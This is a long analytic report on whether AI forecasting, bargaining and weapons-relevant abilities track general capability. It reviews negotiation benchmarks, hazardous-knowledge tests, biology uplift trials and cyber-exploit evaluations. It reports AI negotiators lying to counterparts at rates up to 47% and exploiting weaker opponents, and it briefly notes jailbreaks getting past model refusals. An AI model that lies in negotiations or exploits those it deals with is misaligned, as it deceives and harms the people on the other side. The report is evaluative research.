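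Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the trends had broken, which penalises forecasters who expect trends to continue. The measles result is more convincing because they used every suitable season from 1928 to 1962, whether or not the outbreak was severe. The models they tested had ECI scores between 114 and 155, well below the current best, and most of the tests outside Freeciv used minimal reasoning. More reasoning might not help, though, since in Freeciv the correlation was even more negative (−0.56) among models that reasoned before answering.

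Telling the models what the numbers represented sometimes helped a great deal. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date of the COVID-19 data, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39. In the hyperinflation cases, naming the data made no difference, even though the models could identify the crisis when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices but still extrapolated the trend, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

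These results matter for sequencing because epidemics and financial crises are among the events people most want to foresee. As models become more generally capable, they may get good at yes-or-no forecasts but remain bad at judging how large an outbreak could become. However, the COVID-19 result suggests that developers can sometimes fix this without a more capable model.

AI systems have also struggled to forecast the effects of decisions, which policymakers often want to know. Alexander reports that around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on questions about what would happen under a given condition than on ordinary ones. The models of 2024 had a related problem with pairs of events. When Karger and colleagues included questions about whether both, one or neither of two events would happen, the best model scored 0.130, worse than the 0.076 superforecasters would have scored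 even if they had treated the events as unrelated. The experts Alexander spoke to expect conditional forecasting to improve gradually as models become more capable.

According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. Some experts doubt that AI progress is especially hard to forecast. If it is, AI forecasters would be least reliable at predicting when each AI ability will arrive, which is what sequencing depends on.

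## How closely bargaining and strategic play follow general capability

Bargaining is harder to compare with general capability than forecasting is, because a negotiator's result also depends on who is on the other side, while a forecast's accuracy doesn't depend on other forecasters. Across a wide range of models, the more capable ones bargain better. Among the leading models, though, the ranking depends a good deal on how success is measured, on each model's bargaining style and on its opponents.

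### A bargain in numbers

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $225,000 for a house and a buyer will pay no more than $235,000. These limits are their *reservation prices*, which each keeps secret. The prices between them form the *zone of possible agreement*, where both sides do better than without a deal. The *joint surplus*, the total gain from a deal, is $10,000 at any price in the zone. At $228,000, the seller gains $3,000 and the buyer $7,000, so their *surplus shares* are 30% and 70%.

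Now suppose the seller also wants to stay in the house for three more months, which is worth $4,000 to the seller and costs the buyer $1,000. Adding this to the deal raises the joint surplus to $13,000. If the price also falls to $227,000, the buyer still gains $7,000 and the seller's gain doubles to $6,000.

Finding a trade like this is *creating value*, and fighting over the price is *claiming value*. They require different skills. To create value, the seller has to mention wanting to stay, and the buyer has to notice that they would give up little by agreeing. To claim value, it helps to hide such facts, open with an extreme offer and concede slowly. If the seller admits to wanting three more months, the buyer may charge $3,900 for them.

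Progress in the two skills also looks different in test results. Joint surplus has a maximum, and models can get closer to it over time. Surplus shares always add up to 100%, so the average share would still be 50% even if every model became a much better bargainer. A tournament scored by shares can rank models against one another, but testing whether they are all improving requires an opponent that stays the same. Joint surplus matters more for preventing wars or agreeing on treaties, since two countries gain little if their negotiators only become better at taking from each other.

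### Stronger models create more and take more

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. The models divided a set of items in one type of game, negotiated a treaty in another, and decided which shared projects to fund in the third. The researchers measured general capability by ratings from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. They also varied how far the players' interests conflicted, how long the models could reason, and how many models played, up to ten.

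More capable models raised the joint surplus but also took more from weaker opponents. Together, these effects can leave the weaker side worse off. If the joint surplus rises from $10,000 to $12,000 but the weaker side's share falls from 50% to 35%, its gain drops from $5,000 to $4,200. Zhang and colleagues found that the change from fair to exploitative play already happens within the current range of frontier models.

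The April 2026 thesis version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* used two standards of fairness. For the items and the treaty, it used the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. In the house sale with the delayed move, that would mean $6,500 each. For the shared projects, it used Lindahl cost sharing, under which people pay according to how much they value a project.

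Treaty bargaining stayed more stable than the other two games when players differed in capability, but the thesis version found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and the diplomatic accords. The two versions may differ in their games or their measures of the effect. Until the reason for the discrepancy is clear, it would be unwise to assume that treaties protect a country with a weaker AI negotiator. Early experiments with more than two players also suggested that a capability advantage can grow when coalitions form.

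Two results fit less well with the idea that bargaining simply follows general capability. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that more capable models did not always outperform less capable ones when competition was intense. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably improve their bargaining, although it seems to improve their forecasts.

Comparisons with ordinary benchmarks give similar results. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) had models haggle as buyers and sellers, and compared the results with the models' scores on MMLU, HumanEval, MATH and GPQA. Models with higher scores generally won more often and got better prices, but the match was far from exact.

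### Why one study found no improvement

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, concluded instead that bargaining does not improve with better models. They used the house sale above, with the same two reservation prices and an asking price of $240,000. They had each of four models play both buyer and seller in 100 negotiations, and compared the results with those of people in the same situation.

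People usually settled at $230,000, the middle of the zone. The median price was $225,000 for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1 nano. So o4-mini, the only reasoning model of the four, was further from the human result than the tiny GPT-4.1 nano.

But all four are small, cheap OpenAI models, and such a narrow group would show little correlation with general capability even if a wider one showed a strong correlation. The test also gave a better model no way to stand out. Only the price was negotiable, so every deal in the zone created the full $10,000. With the same model on both sides, a price of $225,000 is very bad for the seller and very good for the buyer, so it is hard to tell from the price whether the model bargains well. Shah and colleagues in effect treat resemblance to people as skill.

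Their other measures describe how each side's offers move. They fit the offers with the curve

offer = d + b × tanh(a × round − c)

where a is the pace of concessions, b is half the total distance the negotiator moves, c sets the timing and d is the central price. From this they calculate a rigidity index, 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T), where T is the number of rounds. It is near 1 when a negotiator makes nearly all its concessions in one short burst. But the typical negotiation lasted only five or six rounds, and a curve with four adjustable numbers can fit five or six offers closely whatever strategy produced them. Nor is it obvious that a better negotiator should be more rigid, or less.

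More worryingly, bargaining power had little effect on the prices the models agreed to. Shah and colleagues wrote six versions of the scenario, varying whether the buyer and seller had good alternatives and plenty of time. When the prompt also described the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4.1 nano settled at or near $235,000 in all six versions, and GPT-4o mini always settled at $225,000. A competent negotiator would not treat a desperate seller and a confident one alike. The prompts may be partly responsible, since they gave both the strong buyer and the weak buyer a target price of $225,000, so a model that opened at that price was following its instructions.

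This study tested a narrower group of models on a task in which they could not increase the joint surplus, so it doesn't contradict the larger one.

Some older models show the same lack of progress on a test that defines success more clearly. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) scored buyers on the money they saved, how far they brought down the asking price and whether they got the product they wanted. Averaged over nine kinds of market, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.26 and GPT-4o scored 1.25, although GPT-4o is far more capable in general. Google's larger model scored higher, as expected, with 1.38 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.04 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

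### Creating and claiming among leading models

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested creating value and claiming value separately, using exercises from business-school negotiation courses. In one exercise, a recruiter and a candidate discuss salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms. In another, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm that thinks regulators will probably reject it. The inventor is more optimistic, so both sides can gain from a smaller payment now and a large bonus if regulators approve the invention.

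To measure value creation, Zhu and colleagues had each model negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself and divided the joint surplus by the maximum possible. To measure claiming, they had different models negotiate with one another and ranked them by the shares they took. They ran each model alone and with scaffolding, which kept track of what the other side seemed to want and set goals and tactics for each round. These are the results for seven of the 13 models:

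| Model | Surplus created, alone | Surplus created, scaffolded | Claiming rank, alone | Claiming rank, scaffolded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 95% | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 94% | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 94% | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 96% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% | 5 | 11 |

The claiming ranks come from negotiations over several issues. Without scaffolding, Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of 13 models at claiming value but one of the worst at creating it with a copy of itself. The rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.16 across the models. Many of the claiming scores were too close to separate, which lowers this figure, but noise is unlikely to explain the result for Opus. It created significantly less surplus than pairs of business students, who averaged 87%.

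With scaffolding, the correlation between creating and claiming value was about 0.8, and no model was significantly worse than the students at creating value. Opus recovered half of the surplus it had missed, so it already had the ability to find those gains but needed a routine for looking for them. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were already above the students and did not measurably improve. The scaffolding therefore mostly removed differences in how the models approached the task, and the remaining differences were more like differences in a single bargaining ability, though thirteen models are too few to say this with much confidence.

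The ranking changed again when the models negotiated only over price. GPT-5 was well ahead of every other model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was near the bottom. Newer models weren't reliably better. Across all scenarios combined, without scaffolding, GPT-5 ranked ahead of GPT-5.2, and there was no clear difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro.

Part of this unevenness comes from how Zhu and colleagues chose the models. They started with 326 and kept only those that passed several checks, such as always walking away from a sale when no deal was possible. This removed the weak bargainers, which lowers any correlation with general capability.

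Zhu and colleagues also had students negotiate against GPT-5. In a property sale where only the price was open, GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus, a statistically significant lead both with and without scaffolding. In a negotiation over a job offer, the students took 54%. GPT-5 had scaffolding for this exercise, and the students had just had lessons on this kind of bargaining. The analysis included only 40 sessions, so that difference could easily be chance. GPT-5 was also exceptionally good at haggling over a price, so another leading model might not have beaten the students in the property sale, although Zhu and colleagues treat GPT-5 as a representative frontier model.

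### Bargaining style

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of what successful claimers do. Five models played buyer and seller in every combination, including against themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, for 15,000 negotiations in total. A deal could benefit both sides for 400 of the items, and for the other 200 the only sensible outcome was no deal.

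OpenAI's o3 took the largest share in both roles, 47% as a buyer and 77% as a seller. Sellers generally did better because they named a price first. As a seller, o3 opened at an average of 3.04 times its reservation price, while the other four sellers opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any of them. Despite its high opening prices, o3 also completed the most deals, 98% as a buyer and 96% as a seller.

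By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer and took only 24% of the surplus, yet it still closed the lowest share of deals, 86%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came second in both roles, and the order of the other three models depended on the role. The results therefore fit a link between bargaining and general capability at the top of the ranking. Bergemann and colleagues give more weight to strategy, and argue that performance is not an inherent property of a model's scale. Five models are too few to settle the question. Every model had the same prompt, which recommended aggressive opening offers, so o3 may have won partly because it followed good advice better than the others, as more capable models tend to do.

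A fixed opponent makes it easier to separate skill from circumstance. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated buyer and seller whose every decision follows known rules. A language model puts those decisions into words but can't change them. The simulated negotiator has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Thirteen models each faced it in the same 1,800 negotiations.

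These are some of their average shares of the available surplus when a deal was possible, counting a failure to agree as zero:

| Negotiator | Share of surplus |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% |
| Rule that gives up 30% of the remaining room at each offer | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19% |

GPT-4o mini, by far the oldest model, failed to close nearly half of the possible deals and did worse than a one-line rule. Every other model closed well over 90%. This is a large gap between old and new models, as expected if abilities improve together. Among the newer models, general capability is a poor guide to bargaining performance. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than the version before it, and although GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4, both lost to Gemma 4, a fairly small model that anyone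 can download.

These differences are unlikely to be noise, because the margins of error are under two points. When the researchers replaced the invented prices with real ones from Amazon, the ranking of the 11 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the simulated opponent was the same both times, so a model whose approach happened to work against it would have done well in both. The result is good evidence of skill at this kind of haggling, but weaker evidence of skill at bargaining in general.

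Each model also kept a recognisable style however the simulated negotiator behaved. Some opened with an extreme price and held to it, some opened that way and then conceded, and others accepted early. Friendly or threatening language could still sway them. All 13 models took a smaller share when the other side's messages gave useful hints about its stance. Claude Opus 4.6, the overall winner, had one of the largest losses, about 6 percentage points. Apparently, a model that reads tone well may respond by conceding when it should hold firm.

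Honesty is another part of style that has little relation to capability. In *PieArena*, other language models judged how often each negotiator lied, and people checked a sample of the judgements. The lie rate was 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. When two opponents differed in lying by a typical amount, the one that lied more tended to get about 2 percentage points more of the surplus. Negotiators with a better reputation for fair dealing tended to get a slightly smaller share.

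Models also lied more when only a price was at stake. The lying rate for o4-mini rose from 6% to 47%, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. This would be a serious fault in a treaty negotiator, since an agreement depends on each side believing what the other discloses.

### What the opponent changes

The share of the surplus that a model wins depends on both negotiators. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, o3 as a seller took 88% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68% from a copy of itself. Across all pairings, the buyer's share ranged from 12% to 62%. Testing a model against a single opponent could therefore give a very misleading idea of how good it is.

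Strong bargainers also caused weak ones to make irrational deals. When the buyer's limit was below the seller's, any deal would lose money for at least one side. GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Copies of o3 never made such deals with each other.

A model's weaknesses in bargaining can be specific to one type of opponent. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had nine model variants divide items that each side valued differently. They then treated choosing a model as a move in a larger game and asked which models people would choose if they knew what the others had chosen. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o gave the best mix of total gain and fairness and were the hardest to exploit, even though o3-mini is much better than GPT-4o at mathematics. A simple, unintelligent program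 that rigidly refused to concede exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models.

### Training a model to bargain

If bargaining depends so much on style, developers should be able to change it without building a more capable model. Bergemann and colleagues tried this with two small models, Qwen3 8B and 14B. They first trained each to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, had conducted with itself. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. After reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 as the opponent, the models closed more deals but lost some of their gain in surplus share.

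The first stage seems to have taught the models to hold out for good terms, and the second to reach an agreement. Bergemann and colleagues trace this conflict to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a foolish acceptance. A better reward might avoid it. The models learned more than a list of prices in the first stage, since one of the changes it produced, more even performance across cheap and expensive items, carried over to opponents they had not met in training.

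Doubling a fixed model's share of the surplus is the kind of large, specific gain that sequencing would need. But Bergemann and colleagues measured only bargaining. Training on DeepSeek-R1's negotiations might also have improved the models' general planning or arithmetic, or harmed other skills, and either would change what the experiment implies. Most of the gain also came from claiming a larger share of the surplus, which doesn't increase the joint surplus once a deal is certain.

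Feedback can help even without further training. Oh and colleagues improved buyers' results by including their three-part score in the prompt. Fine-tuning models on examples that people preferred also improved results. In Smithline's games, a little strategic advice in the prompt reduced the most blatant mistakes.

### Diplomacy and other games

Strategic games give less evidence about co-movement than bargaining tests do, and the results depend on the game. In Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and can break them, larger general-purpose models do clearly better than smaller ones, and even models with 24 billion parameters can complete a game. (Cicero, the program that first played it at a human level, was a purpose-built system with a separate planner.)

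Colonel Blotto is a game without conversation in which two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. The best choice depends on guessing how the opponent will reason. Language models have submitted simple, stereotyped plans and lost to people, who tended to think a moderate number of steps ahead. Thinking further ahead doesn't always help, because a plan designed to beat a brilliant opponent may lose to an ordinary one.

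Researchers often score models in strategic games by how close their play comes to a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, object that this ignores how deeply a model reasons about its opponents. Against a weak opponent, the equilibrium strategy may also win less than one that exploits the opponent's mistakes, so a model that plays well could get a low score.

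Other games combine so many skills that a single result is hard to interpret. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) combines auctions, hidden offers, bluffing and bargaining in a game of 50 to 60 turns, because earlier tests examined these one at a time. A model that wins will probably be good at keeping track of a long game, a skill that general capability predicts fairly well. If the models that win such games also score high on the ECI, the reason may be memory and planning more than bluffing.

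### How far general capability takes a negotiator

The strongest evidence that bargaining needs general capability comes from models that fail. TERMS-Bench gave some models the simulated negotiator's hidden limit, urgency and stance. GPT-4o mini couldn't use this information, and 98% of its gap to a near-optimal strategy remained. Claude Opus 4.7 closed its whole gap when given the same facts, but only 1% of it when given accurate probabilities instead. Its remaining difficulty was deciding what to do while unsure about the other side.

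Arithmetic accuracy made a similar jump between generations. In *PieArena*, GPT-4.1 calculated a deal's value correctly 5% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so every time. But Grok 3 was right only 15% of the time and still ranked third at claiming value. Calculating a deal's value correctly makes a negotiator more dependable, but evidently doesn't determine who gets the better terms.

Past that level, which models released since about 2025 have mostly reached, general capability no longer explains most of the differences. Models of similar strength vary in how hard they push, how they react to pressure and whether they lie, and developers may have set these habits without meaning to. Training an assistant to be agreeable, for example, could easily make it concede too fast. Developers therefore seem to have more room to shape bargaining than forecasting, since they can change a habit more cheaply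 than they can raise general capability. The same effort could just as well produce a model that exploits weaker parties, and a company selling an agent to one side of a deal has more reason to pay for that.

These results don't show whether AI will soon help countries reach agreements. GPT-5 already finds 96% of the possible surplus in a job negotiation, so that test can't measure much further progress. Every negotiation in *PieArena* had two parties, and each knew exactly what every outcome was worth to it. Governments negotiating a treaty often disagree internally about what they want, and other countries can block the result or refuse to join. Zhu and colleagues say their benchmark leaves out both problems.

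## How closely weapons-relevant abilities follow general capability

Models' scores on written tests of hazardous knowledge track general capability about as closely as their scores on ordinary exams do. The practical danger that comes with those scores varies by field. In cybersecurity, models with high scores have also built working exploits for real software. In biology, a large laboratory trial found that AI models from mid-2025 gave beginners at most modest help.

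### Knowledge tests, agentic tests and uplift trials

A *knowledge test* consists of questions with known answers, often multiple-choice. An *agentic test* gives a model tools and a goal, such as taking over a simulated computer network, and records how far it gets on its own. An *uplift trial* compares people who have AI with people who have only the internet. If 5% of people complete a task without AI and 10% complete it with AI, the *risk ratio* is 2.

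A model may know every fact an attack requires and still lose track of a plan with 30 steps. Even a model that finishes the plan may provide little uplift if its users could have found the same help through a search engine or lack the manual skill to follow its instructions.

### Hazardous knowledge in 2024

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* which AI safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. They calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of the models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then correlated this capability score with results on many safety tests.

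One of those tests was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge someone could misuse. The published correlations are negative, but only because Ren and colleagues scored every test so that higher meant safer, and on this test a safer model is one that knows less. With the signs reversed, the correlations are:

| Field | With general capability | With computing power used in training |
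|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

These correlations are high, but similar to those for harmless subjects. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance in the ordinary benchmarks, so a typical benchmark had a correlation of about √0.708, or 0.84, with it. The differences between the three fields mean little, since with only 26 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.94 for biology and from 0.62 to 0.91 for chemistry.

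The models also ranged in size from half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. If their general capability had varied half as much, a correlation of 0.875 would have dropped to about 0.67. All of them are far weaker than current models, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Ren and colleagues also tested the models with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. More capable models resisted slightly less well, with correlations between capability and resistance of −0.28 to −0.43 on three tests. Two of these correlations are too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample this small. Still, the results give no reason to expect models to become harder to misuse as they learn more hazardous material.

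### The Virology Capabilities Test

WMDP mostly tests textbook knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to practical work, because its questions are about solving problems that come up during experiments. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the VCT, even within the experts' own specialities. The experts' scores were surprisingly low, averaging 21.1% on the questions without images.

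The format explains much of this. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. Someone who judged each of six statements correctly 77% of the time would get the question right only about 21% of the time (0.77⁶). Random guessing would answer 6% of four-statement questions correctly and 0.1% of ten-statement ones. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not ask colleagues or a language model.

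Beam scored among the best models on the 107 of the VCT's 279 questions that don't need images. *Beam Model Technical Report* treats this result as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, which is different from the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

High scores by a few leading models show how good models have become at virology questions, but establishing a correlation with general capability requires results from many models. How quickly other developers catch up offers a rough clue. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI evaluated the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks. If biology skill needed much separate work, we might expect a larger gap in biology.

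### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Zhang and colleagues measured how much AI helped novices on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Some novices could use leading models of mid-2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had also taken four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

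The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were sometimes ignoring good answers or making them worse. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. However, the six question-and-answer tests relied on only ten people without a scientific background, who switched between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, with technical training, did the longer programming tasks.

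In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model a virology workflow, and nobody taught them the techniques. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

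The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of 77 did so with AI (5.2%) and five of 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a wide 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 because so few people succeeded. The trial gives no evidence that AI helped people finish, but it can't rule out that AI doubled their chances.

Other measures looked somewhat better for AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a risk ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people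 finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

The two studies used models of roughly the same generation, so the difference between a fourfold gain and one of perhaps 40% comes mostly from the tasks. In the laboratory, AI gave usable step-by-step instructions for some procedures but often recommended the wrong materials for others. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the manual work. People in the AI group also became less convinced over time that the models were helping.

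Models have improved a lot since then. GPT-6 Astra scores about 16 ECI points higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI released as the trial was ending. A stronger model should recommend wrong materials less often, and it might explain physical techniques better. But the trial can't show how much of the difficulty would remain, because it compared AI with no AI, not weaker models with stronger ones.

### From cyber skills to complete attacks

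A model can carry out a whole cyberattack using only a computer, so agentic tests resemble the real activity much more closely in cybersecurity than in biology. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two types of agentic test. Its short tasks each test a particular skill, at levels from a technically minded beginner to a professional with over ten years' experience. Its *cyber ranges* are simulated networks in which a model has to plan and complete a long attack. One range has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

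The same model can do noticeably better on short cyber tasks than on long ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a 32-step cyber range. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 on the range until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether such a model lacks a particular cyber skill or just can't sustain a long plan. If the problem is sustaining a plan, any general improvement in long tasks would also make the model a better attacker.

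Long tests can also hide progress until a model is fairly good. The security company Irregular built CyScenarioBench, on which a model gets credit only for completing a whole scenario. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the results that developers had published, in system cards (a developer's reports on tests of its own models) and similar documents:

| Model | Scenarios completed |
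|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Muse Spark | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark both scored zero, but one may still be stronger than the other, since either might complete most of a scenario and get no credit. A modest general improvement could therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. OpenAI counts a cyber range as solved if a model succeeds at least once in 16 tries. A model that succeeds on 10% of tries would pass this test 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). This may be a fair measure for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but it exaggerates the danger if a first failure alerts the defenders. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

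### A jump in one part of cybersecurity

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities. To judge whether the model was exceptional, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, the Cyber ECI. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

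A model can be ahead of the trend over time in cybersecurity without being better at it than its general capability predicts, because a model that was unusually good at everything would also be ahead. Mythos Preview's uneven advance is better evidence of a specific skill. It was clearly far better than earlier models at exploiting software flaws, which is what most of the benchmarks measure, but its advantage in finding flaws was much less certain.

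The recent rise in recorded software flaws may overstate how much better AI has become at finding them. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but people were also searching much harder because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such work. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

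GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, also has an uneven profile. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) repeats Zhipu's report that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests models on past software flaws, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. The CyberGym result could reflect a specific skill, perhaps from training on similar tasks. But Epoch AI had already judged CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models scored so close to the maximum that small differences between their scores were not very informative.

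Success on these tests carries over to real software. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for Firefox from security fixes that had not yet reached users. By late October, after a rush of critical flaws came to light, Lambert thought that the cyber risks of AI models had begun to materialise (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). The number of flaws researchers disclose is a poor measure of harm, though, because defenders find many of them first.

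### How far open-weight models trail in cyber and overall

*Open-weight* models can be downloaded and run by anyone. If they trailed the best closed models by the same amount of time in every field, that would suggest that cyber ability improves with general progress. A longer lag in cybersecurity would suggest that developers need to do some separate work to improve it.

At first glance the lag is much longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the October 2026 estimate for GLM-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a lag of about three months for overall capability. The two figures come from different models, scales and dates, however, as do several others:

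| Source | Date | Open-weight model | What the scale covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average of leading models | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | 3 months |

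Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, after Barry's estimate. Raschka measured how far it lagged behind public closed models by finding the day one first reached its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The lag was 64 days at release and had grown to 93 days by 3 December, and it increases daily until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in cybersecurity might be shorter or longer than GLM-5.3's.

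Epoch AI's own general estimate of 4 months is a better comparison for the cyber figure, although it is five months older. By that comparison, cybersecurity seems to lag by an extra two or three months. But Epoch AI also gives the general gap as 8 ECI points, which would be nearly 7 months at 14 points a year. Because progress comes in steps, looking back to an earlier score and dividing points by an average rate can give quite different answers. Here they differ by about three months, which is at least as large as the extra lag in cybersecurity.

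Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, so a lag of that length isn't specific to weapons-relevant skills. The jump in cyber ability with Mythos Preview may have lengthened the cyber lag, since an open-weight model just short of that level would match only closed models from before April.

Still, open-weight models quickly caught up with much of that jump. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, an ability Anthropic had first announced in Mythos Preview about five months earlier. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also named GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable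 open-weight model. CAISI had judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### Codebreaking as a by-product of mathematics

A weapons-relevant ability can come from a skill that people want for other reasons. Encryption, for example, is secure only as long as certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, so a model that gets better at research mathematics may also get better at finding weaknesses in encryption.

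Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found in July with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. CyberScoop reports that the model, working with a human researcher, halved HAWK's effective key strength by finding a hidden symmetry in its underlying mathematical structure. The other attack works on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

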